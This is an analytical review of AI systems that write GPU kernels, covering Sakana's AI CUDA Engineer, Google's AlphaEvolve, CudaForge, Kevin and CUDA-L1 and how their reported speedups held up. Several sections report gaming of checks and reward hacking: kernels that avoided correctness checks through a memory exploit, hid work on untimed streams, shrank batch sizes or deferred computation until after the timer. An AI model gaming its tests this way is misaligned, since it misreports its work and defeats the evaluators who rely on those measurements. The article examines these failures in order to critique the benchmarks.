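Sakana first amended the February paper, acknowledging that the system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases". The new chart of Level 1 results shows 4.13x for instance normalization instead of the advertised 381x. The best result for lower triangular matrices is the 4.41x from the crossover test. That is believable for a kernel that skips the zeros, because it is below the 6x ceiling.

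The amended paper still claimed speedups of at least 50x for fused 3D convolutions and for multiplication by a diagonal matrix. These kernels returned the right numbers, but the tasks were faulty:

- For the diagonal matrix, the system reported 57x. This is the task with the wasteful PyTorch program, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had gained 13x in the first KernelBench tests.
- One 3D convolution task is the one whose correct output is always zero. The system reported 85x here, and a first translation by DeepSeek-R1 had reached 112x before any search.
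- Another convolution task, at 84x, is the one that applies softmax to a single number, so its output is constant too.

A constant is the correct output for two of these tasks, so no correctness check can reject a kernel that returns it. Someone has to read the task to see that the speedup is useless.

Sakana withdrew these claims as well in September 2025. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) call speedups of 50x to 120x on such tasks fake. They show a new kernel for the softmax task that runs 124 times as fast as eager PyTorch. Its code contains all the loops of the convolution, but nothing uses their result, so the compiler can delete them. The original announcement's web page now contains only the revised paper's abstract.

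### The average without faulty tasks

For the revised paper, Sakana ran a newer version of its system, with newer models, on KernelBench Levels 1 and 2. The average speedup over eager PyTorch was 3.13x on all 200 tasks and 1.49x after the researchers excluded the 88 tasks they list as contaminated. If both figures are simple averages, the excluded tasks averaged about 5.2x.

The filter was broad, which may make 1.49x too low. Some exclusions follow METR's rules, such as the requirement that a task's output depend on its input. But about 60 of the 88 tasks failed only because Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the PyTorch program inefficient or redundant. One of them multiplies matrices, adds a constant and sets negative numbers to zero, which is an ordinary network layer and a fair test of fusion. On the other hand, the remaining tasks kept their single input size and very short running times, which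 favor generated kernels. The 1.49x is therefore a rough estimate, though it falls in the middle of the range Ha had predicted.

### robust-kbench and the speedups that survived

The revised paper also introduces a new benchmark, robust-kbench, with stricter tests and more realistic tasks:

- A kernel must pass on several input sizes, several ways of setting the initial weights and several random seeds.
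- The tolerance is 0.00001, a thousand times tighter than KernelBench's original 0.01.
- The timer averages 2,000 runs after 25 warm-up runs, and the researchers repeated the measurements with other timing methods. The speedups varied in size, but the overall pattern held.
- Some tasks cover the backward pass.

Testing kernels on more input sizes and with a tighter tolerance catches those that are slightly wrong or that work on only one size. These changes alone would not catch the February exploit, because a leftover copy of PyTorch's answer is exact at every size.

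Sakana also changed the search so that language models review each round's eight proposals for compilation, memory and numerical errors, and only the four most promising run on the GPU. In tests on sets of 30 kernels, the three reviewers were right 73% to 82% of the time. They raised the share of working forward kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%. This makes the search more efficient, but the reviewer for numerical errors misjudges a quarter of the kernels, so it can't replace a real test. The cost per kernel fell to about $5, plus an hour and a half on four GPUs.

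The table shows the speedups of the best kernels on an H100. MNIST is a small data set of handwritten digits, and Llama is Meta's family of language models. The last column repeats the lower of each kernel's two speedups, which is the one over the faster baseline.

| Operation | Over eager PyTorch | Over torch.compile | Over the faster baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 12.52x | 0.18x | 0.18x |
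| Llama RMSNorm | 3.93x | 2.39x | 2.39x |
| Llama feedforward block | 1.00x | 1.02x | 1.00x |
| ResNet block | 2.49x | 2.59x | 2.49x |
| MNIST convolution, ReLU and pooling | 3.40x | 5.49x | 3.40x |
| MNIST linear layer | 2.21x | 6.16x | 2.21x |
| MNIST linear layer with ReLU | 2.65x | 5.58x | 2.65x |
| MNIST cross-entropy | 0.91x | 24.87x | 0.91x |
| MNIST linear layer, backward | 1.19x | 1.84x | 1.19x |
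| MNIST linear layer with ReLU, backward | 1.20x | 1.87x | 1.20x |
| MNIST max pooling, backward | 1.14x | 1.09x | 1.09x |
| MNIST cross-entropy, backward | 0.97x | 1.98x | 0.97x |

Eight of the twelve kernels beat both baselines. The geometric mean speedup is about 2.0x over eager PyTorch and about 1.3x over the faster baseline. Generated kernels could therefore still be faster than PyTorch under stricter tests. But the speedups in those tests are far below 10x, except for two extreme figures that each depend on a weak baseline.

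One of these is the 12.52x speedup for LayerNorm, a common normalization step. According to the table, torch.compile ran about 70 times as fast as eager PyTorch on this task, so the eager baseline must have been very slow. An appendix lists torch.compile as the baseline for this speedup, which contradicts the table. Either way, one of the baselines was more than five times as fast as the generated kernel. The paper's main text gives 2.5x as the largest forward speedup, but four figures in the table are higher.

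The 24.87x speedup for cross-entropy, which measures prediction error, has the opposite problem because eager PyTorch beat both torch.compile and the generated kernel. The MNIST tasks are tiny, so fixed overheads probably account for most of their running time. In the paper's example settings, the linear layer processes 64 examples with 128 inputs and 10 outputs each. That takes about 164,000 operations, which an H100 at its peak rate could finish in a few billionths of a second.

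The RMSNorm and ResNet results are better evidence, since both operations occur in networks that people use. The kernel for RMSNorm, a simpler variant of LayerNorm, also beat both baselines on two other NVIDIA GPUs, the RTX 4090 and the A6000, though by smaller margins. The ResNet kernel's speedup over eager PyTorch fell from 2.49x on the H100 to 1.34x and 1.40x on those cards. The ResNet kernel kept its advantage on input sizes the search had not used, whereas the LayerNorm and MNIST linear kernels got worse.

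The Llama feedforward block, which consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, showed no speedup. Such multiplications take up much of a language model's running time, far more than normalization does. If RMSNorm accounted for 5% of the running time, a 2.39x speedup would save 2.9% of the total.

The evolutionary search added less than readers might infer from the table. Without it, Lange and colleagues took the best of 40 attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got speedups over eager PyTorch of 10.91x on LayerNorm, 3.00x on RMSNorm and 2.1x on the MNIST linear layer. On cross-entropy, Claude's best kernel reached 1.83x and was twice as fast as the one from the search. The search had a clear advantage on harder tasks such as the ResNet block, for which none of Claude's 40 attempts produced a result.

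Backward passes gained the least, with speedups between 0.97x and 1.20x. Lange and colleagues suspect the models had seen too few examples of backward kernels. These kernels are also more complicated, because they must combine fusion with recomputing values from the forward pass. At 1.20x, a backward pass takes 17% less time. But all four backward tasks come from the tiny MNIST network, so the results are weak evidence of what a large training run would gain.

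## AlphaEvolve at Google, from May 2025

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve on May 14, 2025. Like Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer, announced three months earlier, it uses language models to run an evolutionary search over programs, but Google reported much smaller kernel speedups. AlphaEvolve made one kernel used to train Gemini, Google's family of language models, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google was already using the faster kernel in production.

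### How the search works

AlphaEvolve's user supplies a working program and a function that scores any new version of it. The user also marks the parts of the program that AlphaEvolve may change. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the system's white paper, describe a loop that repeats these steps:

1. The system draws a parent program from a database of earlier versions, along with a few others as inspiration.
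2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, together with any background the user has provided.
3. A Gemini model proposes edits, each consisting of a passage from the parent program and the code that should replace it.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the scoring function on the new program.
5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database.

The database uses ideas from two older evolutionary methods. One keeps the best program of each of many different kinds, and the other evolves several populations side by side. Both are meant to keep the search from getting stuck on minor variations of a single program, which could happen if it always built on the best one.

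The 2025 version used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer, better ones. Its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions of proposals. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, so it can spend around 100 hours of computing time testing a single program. Users can arrange the tests in order of difficulty, so that bad programs fail early and use little computing time.

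Novikov and colleagues tested how much evolution contributes to AlphaEvolve's results by giving the models the same initial program every time. The results were clearly worse, but both test problems came from mathematics. On several kernel tasks, Sakana's search did only modestly better than repeated attempts, so it is unclear how much of Google's kernel speedup required evolution.

A search like this will exploit any gap in its scoring function, as Sakana had found. Google avoided most of that risk for the Gemini kernel by restricting what AlphaEvolve could change.

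### A rule for choosing tile sizes

Google trains Gemini with JAX and writes custom TPU kernels for it in Pallas. One of these kernels multiplies matrices. Its best tile size depends on the matrix shapes, the chip, any operations fused into the kernel, the memory that neighboring operations need, and compiler details.

Engineers usually choose tile sizes by autotuning or with a heuristic. In autotuning, they time many sizes for each shape and keep the fastest, but they have to repeat this whenever a researcher changes a shape. A heuristic is a rule that calculates a tile size from the shape. A good heuristic works immediately for any shape, but writing one takes a lot of expertise. Google's experts had already written a heuristic, and AlphaEvolve's task was to find a better one.

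Google automatically collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users. AlphaEvolve used half of the shapes to search for a rule for choosing tile sizes, and timed the kernel on real TPUs with the sizes each candidate rule chose. Google kept the other half to test whether the final rule also worked on shapes not used in the search.

A bad tile size can make the kernel slow or exceed the chip's memory, but the kernel computes the same product, apart from rounding, whatever the size. No candidate could therefore win by skipping the computation, as Sakana's kernel had. The restriction also ruled out some possible gains, because AlphaEvolve couldn't fuse further operations into the kernel or restructure it.

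Averaged over its uses, the kernel ran 23% faster with the new rule than with the experts' heuristic. Novikov and colleagues report a corresponding 1% reduction in Gemini's overall training time. They also write that the work took days of automated experiments instead of several months of engineering. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the human effort as "weeks", so the saving in engineering time is a rough estimate.

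The white paper also describes a new method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices, which uses 48 multiplications of single numbers instead of 49. The faster Gemini kernel does not use this method, since AlphaEvolve changed only the kernel's tiling. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubts that the method has much practical value, because it relies on complex numbers, and multiplying two of those takes three multiplications of real numbers. For matrices of real numbers, Davis puts the true count between 50 and 144.

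### The kernel's share of training time

Google doesn't say what share s of Gemini's training time the kernel took up, but setting the saving in Amdahl's formula, s × (1 − 1/k), to 0.01 gives an estimate. The phrase "23% speedup" can mean two things:

- If the kernel ran at 1.23 times its old speed, then s = 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23), or about 5.3%.
- If its running time fell by 23%, then s = 0.01 / 0.23, or about 4.3%.

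Even a kernel that took no time would have shortened Gemini's training by only 4% to 5%. AlphaEvolve achieved about a fifth of that reduction. Doubling the kernel's speed now would cut training time by about another 2%.

These estimates are rough because Google rounded its figures. A saving reported as 1% could be from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would put the kernel's share between about 2% and 8%. The 23% is also an average over many matrix shapes, and Google doesn't say whether it gave more weight to the shapes that take the most training time. If those shapes gained only 10%, the kernel's share would be 11%.

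This kernel presumably handles only some of Gemini's matrix multiplications, because XLA, the compiler that JAX uses, can generate code for ordinary ones without a custom kernel. That would explain why the kernel's share is only about 5%, although matrix multiplication takes up much of a language model's running time.

A 1% saving shortens a 100-day training run by a day. At Google's scale that is worth a lot of money, and later runs that use the kernel benefit too. But the saving only slightly increases how fast Google can train a model.

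### What the 23% leaves out

Only Google can measure the 23% and the 1%, since outsiders have neither Gemini's training code nor the new tiling rule. Davis finds the systems results impressive but writes that Google gives too little information to evaluate them. Several details of the comparison are missing:

- Google doesn't report how close the kernel was to the hardware limit. A rise from 40% to 49% of the chip's peak rate and a rise from 70% to 86% are both 23% speedups. The first would leave room for another doubling, while the second would leave room for only 1.16x.
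- The white paper doesn't compare the new rule with autotuning. If autotuning would have found equally fast tile sizes, AlphaEvolve mostly saved researchers the trouble of running it. If not, it found speed that neither of the usual methods had reached.
- Google doesn't say whether the 23% covers all the shapes or only those it held out.
- It is also unclear whether Google timed Gemini's training with both rules or calculated the 1% from the kernel's share.

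Davis also asks how much human time and computing power went into AlphaEvolve's results, and how many attempts with other settings failed. Google may have tried AlphaEvolve on many kernels and reported only the best one. If so, the 23% speedup would be a poor guide to what AlphaEvolve can do for a typical kernel, though the 1% cut in training time could still be correct.

Still, the claim is more believable than most claims about AI-written kernels. The baseline was a rule Google's experts had written for production use, and AlphaEvolve had no way to cheat on correctness. Google also pays for the training runs, so it had good reason to check that the saving was real.

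### Attention, job scheduling and a TPU circuit

Google also used AlphaEvolve to speed up FlashAttention, an attention kernel that runs on GPUs. The XLA compiler translates a JAX program into a series of lower-level versions before the chip runs it, and engineers seldom edit these by hand. AlphaEvolve edited them directly for one configuration of a language model that Google runs at scale. The kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. The announcement gives the kernel's speedup as "up to" 32.5%. If both percentages refer to speed, the whole module ran between 1.15 and 1.32 times as fast, depending on how its time was divided between the two parts. If each part originally took half the time, the module ran 1.23 times as fast.

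In this case AlphaEvolve could have broken the kernel, because it could change the code itself. The evaluator compared every version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Few teams that generate thousands of kernels could review them this way. The baseline was XLA's compiled code, which Novikov and colleagues describe as already highly optimized. They don't name the GPU, compare the result with the CUDA version of FlashAttention, or say that Google deployed the new kernel. The configuration was for running a trained model, so the speedup saved no training time.

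The largest saving came from a scheduling rule. Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers, often has to deal with stranded resources. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if half its processors are idle. For each new job, Borg finds the machines that could run it, and a heuristic gives each of them a score. AlphaEvolve started from the heuristic in production and arrived at this one:

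score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more than 2 otherwise, so the rule favors machines whose free processors and memory are in the proportion that the job needs. The first two terms favor machines with plenty of both.

For a job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory, a machine with 4 cores and 16 GB free scores −3. A machine with 4 cores and 64 GB free scores about −4.9, because the job would take half of its free cores but only an eighth of its free memory. More jobs like that would use up the cores and leave the rest of the memory unusable.

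Google tested the rule in a simulator on more recent workloads than those used in the search. It then deployed the rule across all its data centers, where measurements agreed with the simulator. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and by May 2025 it had been in use for over a year. As with the tiling rule, AlphaEvolve could not cause errors, because this rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable.

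This is the best-documented of Google's results. Google published the full rule in the white paper, and the gain held up on new data and in long-term use. But outsiders can't reproduce the 0.7%, which depends on Google's mix of jobs and machines, and Google doesn't explain how it estimated how much capacity the old rule would have stranded. The rule makes room for more jobs but doesn't make any program run faster. Its effect on AI training is unclear because it is based only on CPUs and memory, while training mainly occupies TPUs.

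AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit by removing unnecessary bits. TPU designers checked the change, and Google included it in an upcoming chip. However, Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the software that turns such designs into physical circuits independently found the same improvement. The finished chip would therefore probably have been no worse without AlphaEvolve. The announcement doesn't mention that the software also found the improvement.

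### Google's updates and its customers' speedups

In December 2025 Google offered AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) repeated the 23%, 1% and 0.7% figures. *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a review of the system's first year published in May, gives no new figure for Gemini's training. Neither does *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), which announced the general release in July. The 1% figure therefore dates from a version that ran on Gemini 2.0, several generations ago. Google may have found further savings without publishing them, or there may have been little left to gain in the kernels it tried.

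The May 2026 review reports other gains inside Google. AlphaEvolve cut by 20% the extra data that Spanner, Google's database, writes to storage. In two days it found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, which had previously taken people months. Its ideas for compiler optimizations cut the storage space that software takes up by nearly 9%. *Magellan* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to find optimization rules for XLA and LLVM, another widely used compiler.

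The review also quotes Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, on a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next TPUs. If Dean means the circuit from the white paper, his praise seems inconsistent with the earlier description of it as a simple rewrite that other tools also found.

The review's most striking training result comes from the payments company Klarna, which doubled the training speed of one of its largest models and improved the model's quality. Klarna's engineers told Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius that AlphaEvolve had tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks. According to Google Cloud's speaker profile *Rex Lin*, Klarna trains such models on billions of payment events and had to keep the training deterministic, so that a repeated run gives the same result.

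For the whole pipeline to run twice as fast, the parts that AlphaEvolve changed must have taken up at least half of its running time. In Gemini's training, the whole kernel took up about 5%. Klarna's pipeline probably had far more room for improvement than Gemini's, but Google doesn't report how well Klarna's was tuned beforehand or what hardware it ran on. Klarna's engineers also mention "deep architectural rewrites". If these changed the model as well as the code, part of the 2x would come from training a different model rather than from doing the same work faster.

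More is known about the baseline at Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry and drug discovery. The company trains neural networks to predict the forces between atoms, and the review reports that AlphaEvolve sped up both training and use by roughly 4x. *How Schrödinger sped up molecular discovery by 4x with Alphaevolve* (Sanu and Nawalgaria, 2026) identifies the main bottleneck as the Ewald summation, a calculation of long-range forces. Schrödinger's PyTorch code often did this with simple loops that handled one item at a time, and AlphaEvolve replaced them with matrix multiplications that handle many at once.

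GPUs are very slow at loops of this kind, so the 4x came from a weak baseline, much like the 13x for the diagonal matrix in KernelBench. Unlike the KernelBench example, this code was in use at a company, and Schrödinger had no established parallel version to use instead. Only 40 of 5,000 early evaluations produced a program that was both correct and faster than the original, but by the end more than 60% did.

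It is less clear what the 4x measures. The optimization score, which is higher for shorter running times, rose from 7.9 to nearly 30, or about 3.8x. If that score covers only the Ewald summation, training as a whole must have sped up by less than 3.8x. Training as a whole could run four times as fast only if the code AlphaEvolve changed had taken up at least 75% of the original training time. Sanu and Nawalgaria write that Schrödinger next plans to try AlphaEvolve on custom GPU kernels, to see whether it can beat those written by engineers.

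Oak Ridge National Laboratory has used AlphaEvolve for GPU kernels. It ran the search on Frontier, a supercomputer with AMD chips, and checked each kernel's numerical accuracy. A researcher at the laboratory calls the work "an encouraging first step". Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius give no speedup for it.

All these customer results come from Google's promotional material, and in most cases only the customer could repeat the measurement. Independent comparisons with other kernel-writing systems would help, but *JAXBench* (2026), a benchmark for TPU kernels, leaves evaluating AlphaEvolve to future work because that system's design includes no TPU-specific knowledge. *MaxKernel* (2026) describes a dedicated agent for TPU kernels that Google has since developed.

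### Encryption kernels with public code

In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), Gorantala, Tong and colleagues at Google supplied the missing TPU knowledge through prompts, giving AlphaEvolve the chip's specifications, tuning advice and profiler output. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, but it needs between a hundred and a hundred thousand times as much computation and memory as working on unencrypted data. The team started from two libraries that experts had written for TPUs and searched for up to 24 hours on 100 TPU v5e chips, or at most 2,400 chip-hours. Davis had asked for this kind of compute figure, which Google has not given for the Gemini kernel.

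TFHE and CKKS, in the table below, are encryption schemes. TFHE encrypts single bits or small numbers, while CKKS encrypts whole lists of numbers. Bootstrapping is a computationally intensive step that refreshes encrypted data so the calculation can continue.

| Operation | Before | After | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFHE bootstrapping | 10 ms | 4 ms | 2.5x |
| CKKS rotation | 4.85 ms | 3.71 ms | 1.31x |
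| CKKS multiplication | 6.34 ms | 5.36 ms | 1.18x |

Three changes produced the 2.5x speedup. AlphaEvolve first unrolled a loop so that the kernel could load shared data once and use it for several rounds, which cut the time from 10 ms to 7.8 ms. It then split a large array in two, which let the compiler load one part while the chip was working on the other and cut the time to 6.3 ms. The largest gain, to about 3.5 ms, came from deleting a conversion to 8-bit integers. The conversion was unnecessary here because the numbers always lie between 0 and 255, and BF16, a 16-bit format, can represent all of those without losing accuracy.

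The published figures are slightly inconsistent. Blind rotation, which takes up most of the bootstrapping time, fell from 9.4 ms to 3.5 ms. Gorantala and colleagues call this a 2.85x speedup, but those times give 2.7x. They may have divided the 10 ms for all of bootstrapping by 3.5 ms. The 2.5x speedup for bootstrapping is about right, because saving 5.9 ms of blind rotation would reduce the total from 10 ms to 4.1 ms.

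The three TFHE changes are public pull requests (proposed code changes) to jaxite, Google's encryption library. Anyone with access to a TPU v5e can time the code before and after them, so the 2.5x speedup is much easier to check than the Gemini result. However, it is weak evidence of what speedups to expect for neural networks. Google designed TPUs for the low-precision matrix multiplications in neural networks, and they are poorly suited to encryption, so even an expert's encryption code may leave much of the chip's capacity unused.

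The study also shows how much depended on the evaluator. For TFHE, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the new code, decrypted the results and compared them with the expected values. In an early attempt to speed up a logic operation, the evaluator didn't test every value of a small lookup table, and the team had to make it do so to prevent reward hacking. A person still reviews the best program before it goes into the library, because automatically proving that two such programs are equivalent is still an unsolved problem.

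The team first had AlphaEvolve optimize single operations, such as multiplying two polynomials, but this did not speed up bootstrapping as a whole. Moving data between chips, or between a chip and its host computer, can cancel out the time a faster kernel saves. The team then let AlphaEvolve change a larger part of the code and scored each version on the full bootstrapping time, which fell from 10 ms to 5.6 ms.

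## Kernel-writing agents from May 2025 to late 2026

Most kernel-writing systems that followed AlphaEvolve use one of two methods. In a search at run time, the system uses computing power on every new kernel to try many versions and keep the fastest, without changing the language model. In reinforcement learning, developers use the computing power beforehand to train the model. They have it write thousands of kernels and reward the fast ones so that it writes more like them. On KernelBench, both methods produced kernels about twice as fast as PyTorch's. Agents do much worse on newer tests, which compare kernels with the hardware limit or use several GPUs at once.

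### Searching through ideas

The loops of early 2025, such as NVIDIA's with DeepSeek-R1, revised one kernel again and again. Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang (2025), in *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn’t Mean to Publish (Yet)*, found that such loops tend to get stuck, because the model keeps returning to the same few ideas. The three Stanford researchers wanted to produce training data for a future model and built a search that tries more varied ideas. Each round has four steps:

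1. A language model reads the task and the ideas already tried, and proposes new optimizations in ordinary language.
2. It turns each idea into several CUDA kernels.
3. The test program compiles the kernels, compares their outputs with PyTorch's on random inputs and times them.
4. The fastest correct kernels become the starting points for the next round, along with good ones from earlier rounds.

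The researchers ran five rounds on ten Level 1 tasks from KernelBench, using OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the best kernels came from the fourth or fifth round.

The researchers describe one search in detail, for a convolution that PyTorch finished in 1.41 ms. The first CUDA version took 7.02 ms. In round 2, the model rewrote the convolution as a 16-bit matrix multiplication for the Tensor Cores, which reduced the time to 3.46 ms. For round 4, the researchers wrote the idea themselves and supplied a good matrix multiplication kernel from an earlier search. Two rounds of storing repeated index calculations in on-chip memory then cut the time to 1.37 ms, slightly less than PyTorch's. The published kernel takes about 0.78 ms.

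The researchers published five kernels in May 2025, all timed on an L40S:

| Operation | Share of PyTorch's speed | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, 4096 × 4096 | 101.3% | 1.01x |
| Softmax | 111.8% | 1.12x |
| Convolution | 179.9% | 1.80x |
| Convolution, ReLU and pooling | 290.1% | 2.90x |
| LayerNorm | 484.4% | 4.84x |

The fused convolution had a 1.89x speedup over torch.compile. Half a year earlier, o1's matrix multiplication had taken more than eight times as long as PyTorch's, so matching PyTorch was real progress. Ouyang and colleagues also enlarged the tasks until the overhead of launching a kernel no longer mattered, which removes one of the main faults of the first KernelBench scores.

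The choice of baseline still inflates these speedups. The PyTorch programs use 32-bit numbers, while the generated kernels are allowed to use lower precision as long as each output stays within 0.01 of PyTorch's. The convolution kernel did, so part of its 1.80x speedup comes from the number format. For matrix multiplication, PyTorch by default doesn't use the Tensor Cores on 32-bit numbers. Matching PyTorch's speed there is therefore little evidence that a kernel could match cuBLAS, which does use them, on the 16-bit multiplications that take up most of a modern training run.

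For softmax, the loose tolerance is the bigger problem, as in the example from Agarwal and colleagues. The average output is about 0.000015, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass. The 1.12x speedup seems too small to come from a kernel that skips the computation, but the check can't rule out smaller errors.

Each kernel also had to work on only one input size, and PyTorch handled some of those sizes poorly. The convolution takes about 21 billion operations, which an L40S could do in roughly 0.23 ms at its 32-bit peak rate of about 92 trillion per second. PyTorch took six times as long. The LayerNorm input has the shape 16 × 64 × 256 × 256. If LayerNorm treats everything but the first dimension as one row, as in the KernelBench task, there are only 16 rows of 4.2 million numbers each, and a kernel that gives each row to one processor leaves most of the chip idle. That would explain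 how a new kernel could be 4.84 times as fast, and it suggests that the advantage would shrink on a language model's inputs, which have thousands of short rows.

### Adding a profiler

The Stanford search gives the model each kernel's speed but not the reason for it. *CudaForge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits the work between two agents, a Coder and a Judge, so that a profiler can guide the search. The Coder writes a kernel. If the kernel fails, the Judge reads the error and suggests a repair. If it works, the Judge reads the profiler's measurements, decides what is slowing the kernel and suggests a single change. The Coder then sees only its last kernel, the task and that suggestion.

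NVIDIA's profiler reports far more measurements than a model can use well. Zhang and colleagues had o3 write 100 versions of a kernel for each of several sample tasks, picked ten with very different speeds, and looked for measurements that rose or fell with the running time. Twenty-four did so consistently across tasks. In one example, a Judge given all the profiler's measurements made no progress in ten rounds. It misidentified the step causing the problem and recommended a rewrite that was hard to implement. With the 24 measurements, the Judge found that the kernel was limited by memory and read the same input twice. It suggested keeping the numbers in registers, the fastest storage on the chip, after the first read.

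CudaForge, using o3 for both of its agents, wrote correct kernels for 97.6% of the 250 KernelBench tasks, with an average speedup of 1.68x over PyTorch. More rounds raised the average to 2.27x. Each kernel cost about $0.30 in model fees and took about 26.5 minutes on one GPU, compared with about $5 and six GPU-hours for Sakana's revised system. At $0.30 per kernel, it becomes practical to search for a new one each time a model's matrix sizes change.

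### Rewarding a model for speed

A search can't get more out of a model than the model knows, and language models have seen little CUDA. Reinforcement learning tries to fix that by training the model on its own attempts:

1. The model writes a group of kernels for the same task.
2. The test program compiles, checks and times each one.
3. A formula turns the result into a score, the reward.
4. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. It then changes the model's weights to make the above-average kernels more likely and the others less likely.
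5. The process starts again with new tasks and the changed model.

The reward formula determines what the model learns. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the same name from Stanford and the company Cognition AI. Its reward was 0.3 points for a correct kernel plus the kernel's speedup over eager PyTorch, and nothing for an incorrect one. Suppose a group has one wrong kernel and three correct ones with speedups of 0.5x, 1x and 2x. Their scores are 0, 0.8, 1.3 and 2.3, with an average of 1.1. Training favors the last two, which score above the average, and discourages the correct but slow kernel along with the wrong one. When the model got points for code that merely compiled, it learned to write kernels that compiled but did nothing useful.

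Scoring each kernel separately helped for only about 50 training steps. Many kernels got no reward because of one small mistake, so the model stuck to safe, slow designs. The researchers then let the model revise each kernel over several turns, and rewarded each turn with its own score plus 0.4 times the next turn's score, 0.16 times the score after that, and so on. An ambitious design that failed at first could therefore still earn a reward if later revisions worked. For example, if a wrong kernel (score 0) leads to a slow one (0.8) and then to a fast one (2.3), the first turn's reward is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 2.3, or about 0.69.

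Baronio and colleagues started from QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, and trained it on 180 KernelBench tasks from Levels 1 and 2. The final run took 40 steps with 512 kernels each, about 20,000 in all. They tested it on 100 tasks it had not seen, 80 of them newly written. Every model got 16 independent attempts of eight turns, and a task without a correct kernel counted as 0x:

| Model | Tasks solved | Mean speedup, best of 16 | Mean speedup, average attempt |
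|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, before training | 56% | 0.53x | 0.08x |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 38% | 0.78x | 0.27x |
| QwQ-32B, trained on single turns | 82% | 0.85x | 0.35x |
| Kevin | 82% | 1.10x | 0.40x |

Kevin's 1.10x speedup comes from choosing the best of up to 128 kernels per task. Kevin and the model trained on single turns each beat PyTorch on 43% of the tasks, so training over several turns mostly made the winning kernels faster. Kevin beat o4-mini mainly by failing less often. Kevin's mean speedup was about 1.3x on the tasks it solved, and o4-mini's was about 2.1x on those it solved, though o4-mini may have solved easier tasks.

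### CUDA-L1: from 17.7x to 3.12x

In July 2025 the company DeepReinforce announced a far larger gain in *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which reported an average speedup of 17.7x over all 250 KernelBench tasks on an A100, with a maximum of 449x. They later revised the average down to 3.12x and the maximum to 120x. The median is 1.42x.

CUDA-L1 is a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained in three stages. The researchers first trained it on 2,105 working programs written for the KernelBench tasks by six models, including the original DeepSeek-V3. They then trained it on working programs it had written during training, and only then rewarded it for speed. In this last stage, much as in an evolutionary search, the prompt also contained several earlier programs with their speedups, and the model had to explain why some were faster before writing a new one.

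The reward was PyTorch's running time divided by the new program's. To measure it accurately, Li and colleagues timed each candidate for 30 minutes on a GPU that ran nothing else, randomized which program ran first, and threw out results that varied too much. If a speedup exceeded 3x, they repeated the test on a second GPU. These precautions guard against noise, but they don't catch a program that does work the timer doesn't measure, because it will appear just as fast on the second GPU.

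A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at once, but KernelBench's timer measured only the main one. Programs that put their work on another stream therefore appeared to finish almost immediately. Li and colleagues found this in 82 of the 250 programs and attribute an overall speedup of 18x to it, close to the 17.7x they first published. DeepReinforce's project page, *CUDA-L1*, now calls these 18x speedups "entirely fake". The repaired timer waits for all streams, and the reported average on an H100 fell from 17.8x to 2.39x.

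The model found other loopholes during training. Some programs shrank the batch size so that there was less to compute. Others returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the test program compared the results, after the timer had stopped. The researchers added checks for these tricks and a second model that inspects suspicious jumps in speed, and they capped the reward a single program can earn.

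Two unusual tasks raise even the corrected average, which would be about 2.4x without them. The largest reported speedup, 120x, was on a convolution task whose last steps limit every number to at most zero and then to at least zero, so the right answer is always zero, whatever the convolution produces. The program printed in the CudaForge paper for this task still runs the whole convolution through PyTorch, so it is unclear how that version could be 120 times as fast. The second largest, 64.4x, was on the diagonal matrix task that had already produced Sakana's 57x, and the solution was the one-line change to the PyTorch program. Zhang and colleagues looked at the ten programs with the largest reported speedups and found that nine contained no custom CUDA kernel, only calls to PyTorch's own operations.

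At the low end, many speedups were close to 1x because the program fell back to PyTorch. For one matrix multiplication task, the code ran its own kernel but switched to PyTorch's function if anything went wrong, resulting in a speedup of 1.006x.

The median of 1.42x is a better guide, but part of that speedup is possible without a new kernel. A CUDA graph records a series of kernel launches so that the CPU can start them all with one command. When the researchers gave PyTorch's programs CUDA graphs too, CUDA-L1's median speedup fell to 1.20x, and it was faster on 147 of 229 tasks. A commenter on the Hugging Face page for *CUDA-L1* had retested five randomly chosen solutions without CUDA graphs or PyTorch's optional speed settings, and with the timing faults fixed. None reached a 1.5x speedup. DeepReinforce replied that it had fixed the timing and added the stronger baselines.

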